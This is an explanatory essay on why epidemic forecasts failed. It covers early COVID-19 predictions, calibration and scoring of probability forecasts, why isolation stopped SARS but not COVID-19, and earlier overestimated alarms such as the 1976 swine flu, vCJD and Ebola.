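# Why pandemic forecasts fail: the early COVID-19 predictions, the SARS comparison and the record of calibration

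## What an epidemic forecast says and how to tell whether it was right

An epidemic forecast is an estimate of how many people will catch a disease, go to hospital or die of it by some date, ideally with probabilities attached. Governments and hospitals use forecasts to decide how many beds to prepare and whether to close schools. In early 2020 epidemiologists, professional forecasters and public institutions issued many forecasts about COVID-19, the disease caused by a new coronavirus that had begun to spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan. Many of these forecasts wrongly predicted that the outbreak would stay small or end within months, as the outbreak of SARS, a related disease, had in 2003. Some later forecasts were too pessimistic.

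In a well-known forecast from 20 February 2020, a group of superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the World Health Organization (WHO) would report more than 200,000 COVID-19 cases a month later. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. Two weeks later, they saw no reason to revise the forecast, according to the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *New blog*. WHO reported 234,073 cases on 20 March.

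We can call this a miss because the question fixed a quantity, a date and an authority for the count, and the forecasters stated their confidence as a number. "The virus should be under control by spring" fixes none of these, so whoever said it can defend it whatever happens. Even a careful question can become unclear. The public version of this one, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), opened on 28 January with five possible ranges, from less than 10,000 to more than 200,000. Adam's *Modelers Struggle to Predict the Future of the COVID-19 Pandemic* notes that the count jumped in mid-February when the Chinese authorities changed their criteria for recording cases. On 17 February, Good Judgment Open had to rule that clinically diagnosed patients would count alongside those with a positive laboratory test.

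The case counts available on the day of the forecast help show how reasonable 3% was. WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for that day listed 75,748 cases, all but 1,073 of them in China. In the previous 24 hours, China had added 399 cases, an increase of about half a percent, and the rest of the world had added 149. If those daily additions had stayed constant, the total on 20 March would have been about 92,000, far below the threshold.

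But outbreaks don't grow in straight lines, and the world total depended almost entirely on how fast the 1,073 cases outside China multiplied. If China's total levels off at 80,000, the other countries need about 120,000 cases between them to bring the world total to 200,000, so their count has to double just under seven times in 29 days. The table gives the world total for different doubling times.

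| Cases outside China double every | Outside China on 20 March | World total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 19,000 | 99,000 |
| 5 days | 60,000 | 140,000 |
| 4 days | 163,000 | 243,000 |
| 3 days | 872,000 | 952,000 |

The answer to the question depends on whether cases doubled every five days or every four. The count outside China rose from 1,073 to 128,665 in the 28 days to 19 March, doubling about every four days. WHO observed that day that the first 100,000 cases worldwide had taken more than three months and the next 100,000 only 12 days. In fairness to the superforecasters, nobody could have inferred a four-day doubling time from the 20 February figures with much confidence. A good part of the 1,073 cases came from a quarantined cruise ship, the Diamond Princess.

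### How an outbreak grows

The most quoted number about a new disease is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody has acted to slow the spread. With an R0 of 2.5, ten cases lead to 25, and those to about 62. As *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* points out, R0 does not measure how long each step takes. That requires the generation time, the time between a person's infection and the infections they cause.

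If every generation takes exactly the same time T, the link is simple. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a paper on two mosquito-borne viruses, sets it out in two formulas:

R0 = e^(rT)  and  doubling time = ln(2) / r

Here r is the growth rate, the proportional increase in new cases per day. With an R0 of 2.5 and a generation time of five days, r is about 0.18 and cases double every 3.8 days. If the generation time is ten days instead, they double every 7.6 days. Over 29 days, cases of the faster disease grow about 200-fold and cases of the slower one about 14-fold, although each patient infects the same number of people.

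Epidemiologists usually run the calculation backwards because they can't observe R0. They estimate r from the rising case counts, take a generation time from studies of who infected whom, and solve for R0. An error in either input therefore makes the R0 estimate wrong too. If cases double every four days, for example, a generation time of five days implies an R0 of about 2.4, and one of eight days implies an R0 of 4.

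Generation times also vary from one infection to the next, and a more careful formula averages over their whole distribution. *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit* used a distribution with a mean of 3.3 days for the later Omicron variant. If cases double every 2.5 days, the simple formula with T = 3.3 gives a reproduction number of 2.5. Averaging over a gamma distribution with the same mean and a shape parameter of 3 lowers it to about 2.2.

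Growth like this can't last, and immunity is one reason. As people recover, some of the contacts of each new case can no longer catch the disease, and the actual reproduction number R falls below R0, as *Mortality and transmissibility patterns of the 1957 influenza pandemic in Maricopa County* explains for an earlier pandemic. In the simplest model, R equals R0 times the share of people still susceptible, so with an R0 of 2.5, growth stops once 60% are immune. In February 2020 hardly anyone was immune, so immunity was irrelevant to any forecast one month ahead.

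Changes in behaviour can also slow an epidemic, and they can do so within days. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* treats both R and the growth rate as quantities that change over time with social distancing. If people halve their contacts, an R of 2.5 becomes 1.25, and at a five-day generation time the doubling time rises from under four days to more than fifteen. A forecaster who looks a month ahead therefore also has to guess what governments will order and how far people will comply, which virology cannot determine.

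### What the counts show, and when

Nobody counts infections as they happen. An infected person may take days to develop symptoms, then more days to get tested and receive the result. Hospital admission comes later, and death later still. Many people with mild or no symptoms are never counted. Reported cases are therefore fewer than infections and lag behind them.

A change in the spread of the disease can take up to three weeks to show in estimates from testing, hospital and death data, according to the UK government's *The R number in the UK*. Surveys of people's contacts are quicker, with a lag of about a week. In three weeks, infections that double every four days multiply about 38-fold. The lag also means that deaths can keep rising for weeks after a lockdown, even while infections are falling.

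Undercounting does less harm to a forecast if it stays constant. If a country consistently finds one infection in ten, its reported cases have the wrong level but the right growth rate. If that share changes, the growth rate is wrong too. A country that doubles its testing will report faster growth than actually occurred, and one that runs out of tests will report slower growth. On 13 March 2020, Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) named expanded testing, along with continued spread, as something that could push the reported total past 200,000. A forecast can therefore be right about infections and wrong about reported cases, or the reverse, and a score applies only to the one specified in the question. WHO (2026) warns on its COVID-19 dashboard that reported cases no longer accurately represent infection rates, because countries test and report so much less.

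Public debate often confuses projections with forecasts. A projection, or scenario, states what would happen if a given condition held. A forecast states what will happen, so its author has to judge whether the condition will hold. The same Eurasia Group note gives a projection: at the then-current daily rate, the WHO total would reach around 190,000 by 20 March. The daily additions didn't stay the same, and WHO recorded 24,247 new cases on the last day alone. The final total of 234,073 therefore doesn't refute the note's arithmetic.

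It is unfair to count a projection of deaths "if nobody changes their behaviour" as a failed forecast after everybody has changed their behaviour. But it is also too easy for a forecaster whose prediction has failed to call it a scenario afterwards. Both kinds of claim should be judged by their wording when they were made and by whether anybody thought their conditions were likely.

### Judging a probability

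The superforecasters didn't rule out 200,000 cases. They called it unlikely, and unlikely things happen. So in what sense were they wrong?

The usual test is calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, about seven should happen. The forecaster may have been underconfident if all ten happen, or overconfident if only three do.

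If ten independent events each have a 70% chance, exactly seven happen only 27% of the time, and five or fewer happen 15% of the time. Ten forecasts are therefore enough to identify only a very bad forecaster. With a hundred such events, the number that happen will fall between 61 and 79 roughly 95% of the time, so a hundred forecasts are a far more useful test.

A single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Someone who correctly gives 3% to each of a hundred independent events should expect about three of them to happen, and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The forecaster will look foolish if someone picks out that one afterwards. This is why people can read the 20 February forecast so differently. The Winton Centre took it as a lesson in overconfidence that "should humble us all". Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) cited the same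 3% but was more forgiving, on the grounds that the world is full of noise and the best forecasters already do about as well as anyone could. The 3% alone doesn't show which reading is right. Still, anyone who said 30% on the same day gave the actual outcome ten times the probability and deserves credit for it.

Numerical forecasts need a slightly different check. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes a growing consensus that epidemic forecasters should quantify their uncertainty instead of giving only one figure. They commonly do this with prediction intervals, ranges that they say will contain the outcome with a stated probability. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts for the United States from many research groups, asked each team for a median and eleven such intervals, with probabilities from 10% to 98%.

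Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. If a team publishes a 90% interval for deaths in each of 50 states, about 45 of the results should fall within their intervals. If only 30 do, coverage is 60% and the team was overconfident. If all 20 misses are above their intervals, they suggest that the team keeps underestimating the epidemic. The 50 results are not independent, because a new variant or a holiday backlog can push many states outside their intervals in the same week. A fair assessment therefore needs many weeks of forecasts, preferably from more than one phase of an epidemic.

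Forecasters can achieve good coverage simply by making their intervals wide. An interval from zero to the population of the earth would contain every outcome but would be useless. Statisticians therefore also look at how narrow the intervals are. The weighted interval score, which Bracher and colleagues explain, combines the width of the intervals with a penalty for outcomes that fall outside them.

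For yes-or-no questions the standard measure is the Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give it as (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, a permanent 50% scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. The forecast of 20 February comes out at

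(1 − 0.03)² = 0.9409

or about 0.94, close to the worst possible. Had the count stayed below 200,000, the same forecast would have scored 0.0009. For comparison, superforecasters average 0.086 on the set of questions that Kučinskas and colleagues report, after an adjustment for difficulty.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to announce the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 30% chance but announces 3% should expect a score of about 0.28, which is worse than the 0.21 expected from announcing 30%. Here too, the average matters more than any single score. If three out of a hundred events forecast at 3% happen, the forecaster gets three scores of 0.94 and 97 scores close to zero, for an excellent mean of 0.03.

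### The two outcomes

The forecasts of early 2020 drew heavily on SARS, whose final toll was small and is fairly well established. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) lists 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths, a case fatality of 9.6%. The first known patient fell ill in November 2002. On 5 July 2003, WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) announced that health authorities had broken all known chains of person-to-person transmission, just over four months after the virus began to spread internationally.

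COVID-19 has no such clear end. WHO declared an international emergency in January 2020 and lifted it on 5 May 2023 (PAHO, *COVID-19 no longer constitutes a public health emergency of international concern*, 2023). WHO (2023) cited falling deaths and hospital admissions and high immunity in the population. The virus kept circulating, and in the last full week of July 2026, 3.4% of the samples that WHO's surveillance network tested were positive.

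The COVID-19 death toll depends on the method of counting. Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023, some 9,000 times the SARS total. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths over the same years, including 10.4 million in 2021. Excess deaths are deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier trends, so they include unrecorded COVID-19 deaths and deaths caused by the pandemic's disruption of health care. A 2020 forecast that COVID-19 would kill fewer than ten million people by the end of 2023 was right by the reported count but too low by a factor of more than two by the excess-death estimate.

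## Why SARS could be stopped and COVID-19 could not

Anyone who expected COVID-19 to end like SARS was assuming that people would fall ill before they became infectious. SARS patients did, and most were ill enough to go to hospital, where staff could isolate them before they had infected many others. The physician and sociologist Nicholas Christakis said in KFF Health News' *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus … Until It Was Too Late* that people with SARS and the related disease MERS "got sick pretty badly and went right to the hospital". If the new virus behaved the same way, health services could stop it without a vaccine by finding and isolating the sick, and healthy people could carry on as usual.

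The amount of virus in SARS patients' airways and stools seemed to peak between 5 and 10 days after they fell ill, according to *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004). Detailed studies of SARS clusters had found no confirmed transmission from anyone without symptoms. Doctors therefore had a few days to isolate patients before they were most infectious. Throughout the outbreak in Hong Kong, many patients took two days or more to reach hospital, but a two-day delay probably did limited harm because patients became infectious so late.

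### Theta

Fraser and colleagues asked whether the same measures would work against the next new disease. They concluded that this depends on R0 and on a quantity they called theta (θ), the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms at the time. This includes transmission from people who never develop symptoms and from people who have not developed them yet.

Isolating the sick does nothing about that share. If isolation prevents a fraction ε of the transmission that would happen after symptoms start, the reproduction number becomes

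R = R0 × (1 − ε + εθ)

With perfect isolation, ε is 1 and R is R0 × θ, the number of people an average case infects while still feeling well. The outbreak dies out if that number is below one, that is, if θ is below 1/R0.

Suppose, a little more realistically, that isolation prevents 90% of the transmission after symptoms. Then

R = R0 × [θ + (1 − θ) × 0.1]

Two diseases with an R0 of 3 can spread very differently if θ differs, even when hospitals do their job equally well in both cases. If θ is 0.10, R is 0.57, and after five generations, a generation of 100 cases has shrunk to about six. If θ is 0.45, R is about 1.5, and the 100 cases have grown to about 800.

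Fraser and colleagues estimated R0 and θ for four diseases. The last column of the table gives the highest R0 at which isolation alone works, calculated from their values of θ with the 90% formula.

| Disease | R0 | θ | Highest R0 that 90% isolation can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | under 11% | at least 5 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 3.6 to 10 |
| Pandemic influenza | under 21 | 30 to 50% | 1.8 to 2.7 |
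| HIV | up to about 5 | over 80% | 1.0 to 1.2 |

SARS is the only one of the four diseases that stays within its limit across the whole range of estimates. Its θ of 11% is an upper bound, because Fraser and colleagues chose the assumptions that made θ as high as possible. The R0 of 21 for influenza comes from a single outbreak in a boys' boarding school in 1978, and the R0 of a flu pandemic in the general population may be far lower. HIV has a modest R0, but carriers can infect others for years before they develop AIDS.

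All this assumes that patients are isolated as soon as they have symptoms. Fraser and colleagues count any delay as extra θ, since a patient who is coughing at work can infect people as freely as one who feels well. If isolation prevents only 75% of later transmission instead of 90%, a disease with an R0 of 3 escapes control once θ exceeds 11%, so even SARS could have come close to escaping.

Tracing and quarantining contacts can make up for some of this, because quarantine also covers infected people who haven't fallen ill yet. In the model, perfect tracing and good isolation controlled smallpox even at the highest plausible R0. They would not control influenza, because too much transmission happens before symptoms and, with an incubation period of about two days, tracers would reach contacts too late.

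Fraser and colleagues attributed the containment of SARS to an effective international response, but also to the virus itself, which was only moderately transmissible and hardly infectious before symptoms. They warned that the world had been lucky with this virus and that the next one might be different. They recommended that investigators of any new outbreak prioritize measuring θ by contact tracing, and thought the first few hundred cases would be enough. In January 2020 nobody had yet done this for the new coronavirus.

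### The first reports

On 26 January 2020, China's health minister, Ma Xiaowei, told reporters that people could pass on the virus during the incubation period, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus contagious even in incubation stage, China’s health authority says*. This was the first official claim that the virus differed from SARS in this respect. "This is very different from SARS," he said, according to Medical Xpress (2020). But at the same briefing Gao Fu, the head of China's disease control centre, described the disease as "not as powerful as SARS", so listeners could have been either alarmed or reassured.

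UTMB's *GNL In the News* (2020) reported that American scientists wanted a closer look at the Chinese data before accepting the claim that people could spread the virus before they had symptoms. China's national control programme still defined close contacts as people exposed to patients with symptoms, as Yu (2020) pointed out in *A familial cluster of infection*. The paper describes four infected members of a Shanghai family, two who had come from Wuhan and two who had not left Shanghai recently. Yu took the case as a sign that people might be infectious during the incubation period.

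At a US government briefing on 28 January, Anthony Fauci, then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, doubted that asymptomatic transmission would matter much. "The driver of respiratory outbreaks is symptomatic people, not asymptomatic carriers," he said, according to CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. AJMC quotes him as saying that even if asymptomatic transmission occurred, it "has never been the driver of outbreaks" of any respiratory illness.

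Transmission before symptoms can defeat isolation even when it accounts for a minority of infections. If R0 is 3 and θ, the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms, is 0.4, each patient infects 1.2 people on average before falling ill. The epidemic then grows even if every patient is perfectly isolated as soon as symptoms appear. Fraser and colleagues had estimated θ at 30 to 50% for pandemic influenza, the most obvious respiratory precedent.

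Two days after the briefing, doctors in Munich published what looked like a clear example of asymptomatic transmission. *Transmission of 2019-nCoV Infection from an Asymptomatic Contact in Germany* (Rothe, Schunk and colleagues, 2020) described a businesswoman from Shanghai who attended meetings near Munich on 20 and 21 January. She seemed well throughout her stay and fell ill on the flight home. A German colleague from the meetings developed a sore throat and chills on 24 January. On 28 January three more employees tested positive, two of whom had met the German colleague but not the visitor.

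The letter was challenged within days. Camilla Rothe had not spoken to the visitor and had relied on health officials' summary of a telephone call, according to Gulf News' *How the world missed COVID-19's silent spread*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Doctors at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, talked to the woman at length and concluded that she had had symptoms in Germany without recognising them. She had also been taking medicine for fever, officials told the Associated Press in a story included in KFF Health News' press round-up *Can Coronavirus Spread While Patients Don't Have Symptoms?* (2020). The journal Science called the letter flawed on 3 February, and a senior WHO official did the same on Twitter the next day. DW's *Germany* (2020) covered the story under a headline about misinformation. Rothe and colleagues added a detailed timeline of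 the woman's symptoms, based on a new interview on 5 February, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Transmission of 2019-nCoV infection from an asymptomatic contact in Germany* (2020).

The critics were right about the error, but it mattered much less than the reaction suggested. The woman recalled, at most, mild aches and tiredness that she had put down to a long journey. Some scientists suggested that she had mistaken her symptoms for jet lag, according to MPR News' *Silent spread of virus keeps scientists grasping for clues* (2020). Someone who blames her aches on travel will still go to her meetings, and symptoms she doesn't notice can't prompt anyone to isolate her. For the purposes of control, transmission during such symptoms therefore counts towards θ. Merle Böhmer and other government scientists in Germany had drafted their own paper on the cluster, which found that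 patients seemed to be infectious while their symptoms were still too mild to recognise. This was close to Rothe's conclusion.

Many officials nevertheless treated the correction as a refutation. Theresa Tam, Canada's chief public health officer, told a parliamentary committee that the report was incorrect and that people without symptoms were very unlikely to be the key driver of an epidemic, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. In an early statement, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accepted that some spread before symptoms might happen, as with seasonal flu, but said its officials did not believe this was the main driver.

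Better evidence came from the same Munich cluster in the second week of February, when virologists found a mutation that two of the patients shared. The two had crossed paths only briefly, when one passed the other a saltshaker in the company cafeteria, and neither had symptoms at the time. Böhmer, who had been sceptical until then, told WHO and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, but neither included the finding in its regular reports, according to Gulf News.

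Some of the resistance was ordinary scientific caution. "It takes a lot to overturn established dogma," the epidemiologist Mark Wilson told KFF Health News, and he thought that jumping on an uncorroborated finding could be as bad as missing one. Officials also worried about the consequences. They feared that governments would give up on isolation and tracing if they heard that these couldn't reliably contain the disease, and finding silent spreaders would take mass testing, which most countries couldn't yet do. These were reasons to be careful about announcing that a virus spreads before symptoms, but a forecaster should have given them no weight because they have no bearing on whether it does.

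Fauci quickly changed his emphasis. By 5 February he was citing "highly reliable people in China" who had told him they were seeing asymptomatic transmission. He told PBS that he expected it to turn out to be real, but that its extent was still unknown.

### How much spread before symptoms

Forecasts depended on how much transmission was presymptomatic, and early estimates differed widely. *Presymptomatic Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* attributed ten of the 157 locally acquired cases reported in Singapore by 16 March, or 6.4%, to presymptomatic transmission. In one cluster, closed-circuit cameras showed that a woman had sat in the same church seat that two infected tourists from Wuhan had used earlier that day. *Role of presymptomatic transmission of COVID-19* (Zhang, Muscatello and colleagues, 2020) found that at least 15% of 100 secondary cases in Beijing had caught the virus from someone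 who was not yet ill.

Counts like these are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of θ. Investigators can include a case only if they work out who infected whom and when, and many infections can't be traced that way.

*Temporal dynamics in viral shedding and transmissibility of COVID-19* (He et al., 2020) used a different method and reached a much higher figure. It took 77 pairs of patients in which one had infected the other, and modelled how infectiousness must rise and fall around the first symptoms to produce the observed timing. It estimated that 44% of the secondary cases had caught the virus before the first patient had symptoms, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% to 69%. Infectiousness peaked on or before the day symptoms began. A two-day delay in reaching hospital, which had done little to spread SARS, could therefore allow many more COVID-19 infections.

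The estimate was circulating by early March and appeared in a journal on 15 April. In *COVID-19 infectivity profile correction*, other researchers later found that one step of the calculation had mistakenly dropped two data points. Restoring them put the start of infectiousness much earlier than the 2.3 days before symptoms that He and colleagues had reported, but the share of transmission that occurred before symptoms stayed at about 45%.

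Another reason for caution is that the 44% may be somewhat too high for the formula. The pairs came from places where the authorities were actively looking for cases and quarantining people outside their homes. Fast isolation prevents late infections, so early ones make up more of the total. θ would be lower for the same virus in a country that did nothing, and the formula requires that lower value.

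But the conclusion holds even if θ is well below 44%. With an R0 of 3 and isolation that prevents 90% of later transmission, the outbreak escapes control if θ exceeds 26%, which is close to the bottom of the interval. If isolation prevents only 75%, the limit is 11%, and even the Beijing minimum is above it. Isolation alone would have worked under those conditions only if θ were as low as the Singapore count, which certainly missed some transmission.

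The sceptics may have been partly right about people who never develop symptoms. Bender, Brandl and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Asymptomatic and Presymptomatic Transmission in SARS-CoV-2 Outbreak, Germany, 2020*, followed the close contacts of 59 infected people. They found no transmission from those who stayed free of symptoms, and the highest attack rate among contacts who had met a patient shortly before the patient fell ill. The study was small, and the distinction was of little use in February 2020 because nobody can tell which infected people without symptoms will later develop them.

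Until April, officials had largely relied on telling the sick to stay at home. That month the CDC urged healthy people to cover their faces in public. The review *Evidence Supporting Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2* found that most of the case reports of transmission without symptoms published by 2 April were from China.

### What else made the difference

Epidemiologists no longer think that R0 and θ alone determine whether an outbreak can be controlled. In *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) call the pair a useful rule of thumb. Their paper came from a month of discussions among modellers from ten countries and synthesises existing evidence, without adding new measurements. They still say transmission without symptoms is a key reason why the COVID-19 virus continues to circulate and SARS does not.

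The severity of SARS also helped, because a disease that puts people in hospital with distinctive symptoms is easier to find than one that often looks like a cold. The first four German patients in the Munich cluster were all mildly ill, and probably none of them would have been tested without the call from Shanghai. Thompson and colleagues add that a short generation time gives contact tracers less time, because contacts may infect others before anyone calls them. An infection also spreads faster in a crowded, well-connected city like Wuhan than in a rural area, although patients in the city may be diagnosed sooner.

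Whether COVID-19 could be stopped also depends on what "stopped" means. Thompson and colleagues distinguish eliminating a disease locally from pushing R below one, and both from keeping severe cases at a number hospitals can manage. Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and China all pursued elimination of COVID-19 for a time. The Munich cluster ended after 16 infections, thanks to aggressive testing and what Gulf News describes as flawless contact tracing. Testing can find infected people who feel well and would be missed by isolation based on symptoms. COVID-19 could therefore be stopped in some places for a while, but this took far more than the measures that the comparison with SARS implied.

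### Was the comparison reasonable at the time?

At the end of 2020, Fauci told KFF Health News that he wouldn't criticise people who had seen "a pretty good chance" of an outcome like that of SARS or MERS. He called this a reasonable assumption given how little anyone knew in January. He said it was easy to find fault using the "retrospect-o-scope", and asked how ordinary people would have reacted to an order to close down the country because of three or four cases.

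This is fairly reasonable for most of January. SARS and MERS were the natural precedents, doctors believed that neither spread before symptoms, and nobody had a usable estimate of θ for the new virus. A "pretty good chance" also allows for a much worse outcome.

People did not know θ, so they had little reason to be confident about how the outbreak would go. Isolation can end an outbreak within months if θ is below the threshold, but if θ is well above it, the same measures fail and the virus can spread around the world. Someone who thought these two cases about equally likely should have put the chance of a pandemic near 50%, but many of the experts who reassured the public gave it almost no chance.

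The defence is also weaker for later forecasts. China's health minister said on 26 January that this virus was unlike SARS in the respect that mattered most, and Fauci's trusted contacts were telling him the same by early February. The superforecasters gave their 3% on 20 February, when all of that was public, although the Munich saltshaker case was not yet widely known.

Fauci's question about closing the country is about policy and needs a separate answer. A government can decline to shut schools over four cases while its advisers put the chance of a pandemic at 30%. That chance would still justify buying tests and protective equipment, as Christakis thought the United States should have done in the two months gained through China's measures.

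Taiwan and South Korea had the same precedent but acted differently. Amesh Adalja of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told KFF Health News that both had learned the importance of responding fast, with widespread testing, contact tracing and isolation. In the United States, he thought, two decades of good luck with new pathogens had created a "false sense of security". Both lessons fit the facts of 2003, since SARS did go away, and it did so because health workers tracked down the cases. A country that responded fast with testing and tracing didn't need to know θ in advance, because these measures also catch some infected people before they fall ill.

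Adalja was speaking in hindsight and had been warning about the virus since 20 January, so he was hardly neutral. He also overstates the effect of SARS on South Korea, which had only three probable cases in 2003, compared with 346 in Taiwan. The outbreak that shook South Korea's health system was MERS in 2015.

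## Earlier alarms and what they taught forecasters to expect

SARS was only one of the outbreaks that experts remembered in January 2020. Scientists and officials had warned that several other diseases might kill thousands or millions of people, and most killed far fewer. The table compares the best-known figures with the outcomes. Only the range for variant CJD is a forecast with a stated probability.

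| Alarm | Best-known figure | Kind of statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, US, 1976 | 1 million deaths | Worst case, worded as a certainty | 1 death |
| Variant CJD, UK, 2002 | 50 to 50,000 future deaths | Forecast (95% interval) | 94 deaths after 2000 |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2005 | 5 to 150 million deaths worldwide | Projection, if the virus caused a pandemic | 455 deaths by 2020 |
| H1N1 flu, UK, 2009 | 3,100 to 65,000 deaths | Planning range with a worst case at the top | 457 recorded deaths |
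| Ebola, West Africa, 2014 | Over 1 million cases | Worst case, if nobody took further action | About 30,000 reported cases |

### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 a new flu virus spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed about half a million Americans, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) counts 13 serious cases, including one death, and estimates about 230 infections. Nobody ever isolated the virus outside the base.

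On 10 March 1976 a committee of outside experts met at the CDC to discuss a vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair*, an inquiry that a later US health secretary commissioned, found that most members had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They didn't argue about these odds at the meeting because the figures were personal judgements, not scientific findings. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that projections showed "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976".

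So in five days a chance of perhaps one in ten had become a certainty. Mathews had also assumed that the virus would be as deadly as the one of 1918, which nobody on the committee had claimed. His figure of one million is roughly the 1918 toll, doubled because the population had doubled.

*Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (Dowdle, 2006) describes a poll of 15 scientists that spring, which used a method designed to limit bias. They put the chance of further swine flu outbreaks at 10% and thought that an epidemic would probably resemble the milder ones of 1957 and 1968. No further outbreaks occurred, so their forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better, while Mathews's certainty gets a 1.

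Part of the alarm came from a supposed cycle. On 13 February the virologist Edwin Kilbourne had written in the New York Times that flu pandemics came every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and that the next was close. Dowdle, who ran the CDC's laboratory in 1976, rejects this cycle because the epidemic of the 1940s didn't involve a truly new type of virus. Without it, the gaps between the pandemics from 1890 to 1968 are 28, 39 and 11 years. Experts in 1976 expected a pandemic on the basis of three dates, and many in 2020 also relied on a short record, of about six outbreaks, when they expected none.

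### Mad cow disease

Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease that people can catch by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. *Estimating the human health risk from possible BSE infection* (Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues, 2002) gave a 95% interval of 50 to 50,000 for future deaths in Britain from infected cattle. The range was wide largely because nobody knew how long the disease took to develop. The deaths so far could have been most of a small epidemic or the first few of a large one with an incubation period of decades.

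Each further year of data ruled out more of the large vCJD epidemics that had seemed possible. *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2003) put the upper limit on future deaths at about 50,000 using cases to the end of 2000, 7,000 with another year of data, and 540 with the year after that. Annual deaths had fallen from 28 in 2000 to 17 in 2002. The paper's best estimate was 40 more deaths, with a 95% interval from 9 to 540.

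*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) puts Britain's total at 178 cases, and the last known patient died in 2016. Of these patients, 57 died after 2002, well inside the 2003 interval, and 94 died after 2000, inside the earlier interval but near the bottom.

The 2002 forecast gave a range of 50 to 50,000 deaths, which contained the outcome of 177, but people remember it as a wild overestimate. *Forecasting efforts from prior epidemics and COVID-19 predictions* (Nadella, Swaminathan and Subramanian, 2020) lists it among "drastic overpredictions", comparing its upper limit with the outcome. Newspapers also reported a figure of 150,000, which assumed the worst case, in which BSE had spread to British sheep. Neil Ferguson, who led the research, said his team hadn't tried to work out how likely that was, according to FWi's *CJD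 from sheep could kill thousands*. A fairer complaint is that the range was too wide to be of much use to ministers.

A later forecast did worse. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2010 paper that predicted 390 more cases, with a 95% interval from 84 to 3,000. The upper end of that range depended on many silent carriers infecting others. About half a dozen cases followed from 2011 to 2023, so only a large second wave could now bring the total to even the lower limit. Roberts and colleagues think the most likely number of further cases is zero.

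### Flu again, in 2005 and 2009

In September 2005 the Guardian reported a United Nations estimate that a flu pandemic could kill between 5 and 150 million people. The concern was H5N1, a bird flu that had killed some of the people who caught it from poultry. The estimate applied only if the virus began to spread easily between humans. By 2020 it hadn't, and WHO had counted 455 deaths. Nadella and colleagues compared those deaths with a forecast of up to 200 million, but we can't judge the forecasters without knowing how likely they thought the virus was to adapt to humans.

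The H1N1 swine flu of 2009 spread around the world. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) contrasts the 3,100 to 65,000 deaths projected for the UK with the 457 recorded. The 65,000 was a worst case for the health service to prepare for, so the outcome doesn't refute it. The bottom of the range is harder to defend, because it was nearly seven times the recorded toll. In August 2009, *Up to Half of U.S. Population Could Get Swine Flu* (Kerley, Owens and Bass, 2009) reported a scenario from the president's science advisers with 30,000 to 90,000 US deaths. The CDC later estimated that 8,870 to 18,300 people had died there.

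However, recorded deaths are a minimum. WHO's worldwide total of 18,500 is barely above the top of the CDC's range for the United States alone. The 2011 essay *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* attributes this to the agencies' different counting methods. The real British toll was probably also above the recorded 457, though nobody has suggested it was anywhere near 65,000.

Forecasters also made the opposite mistake in 2009, predicting far too few cases. Nadella and colleagues found two studies that predicted 2,000 to 2,500 American cases by June. The actual number was about 100,000. The two errors are compatible because doctors find the most serious cases of a new disease first, which makes an outbreak look both smaller and deadlier than it is.

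### Ebola

In September 2014 the CDC projected that Ebola could infect more than a million people in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January if nobody did anything more to stop it. The epidemic ended with roughly 30,000 reported cases across West Africa. Governments and aid agencies had sent help, and people had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, so the CDC's condition didn't hold. The projection also included an allowance for unreported cases, which the final count leaves out.

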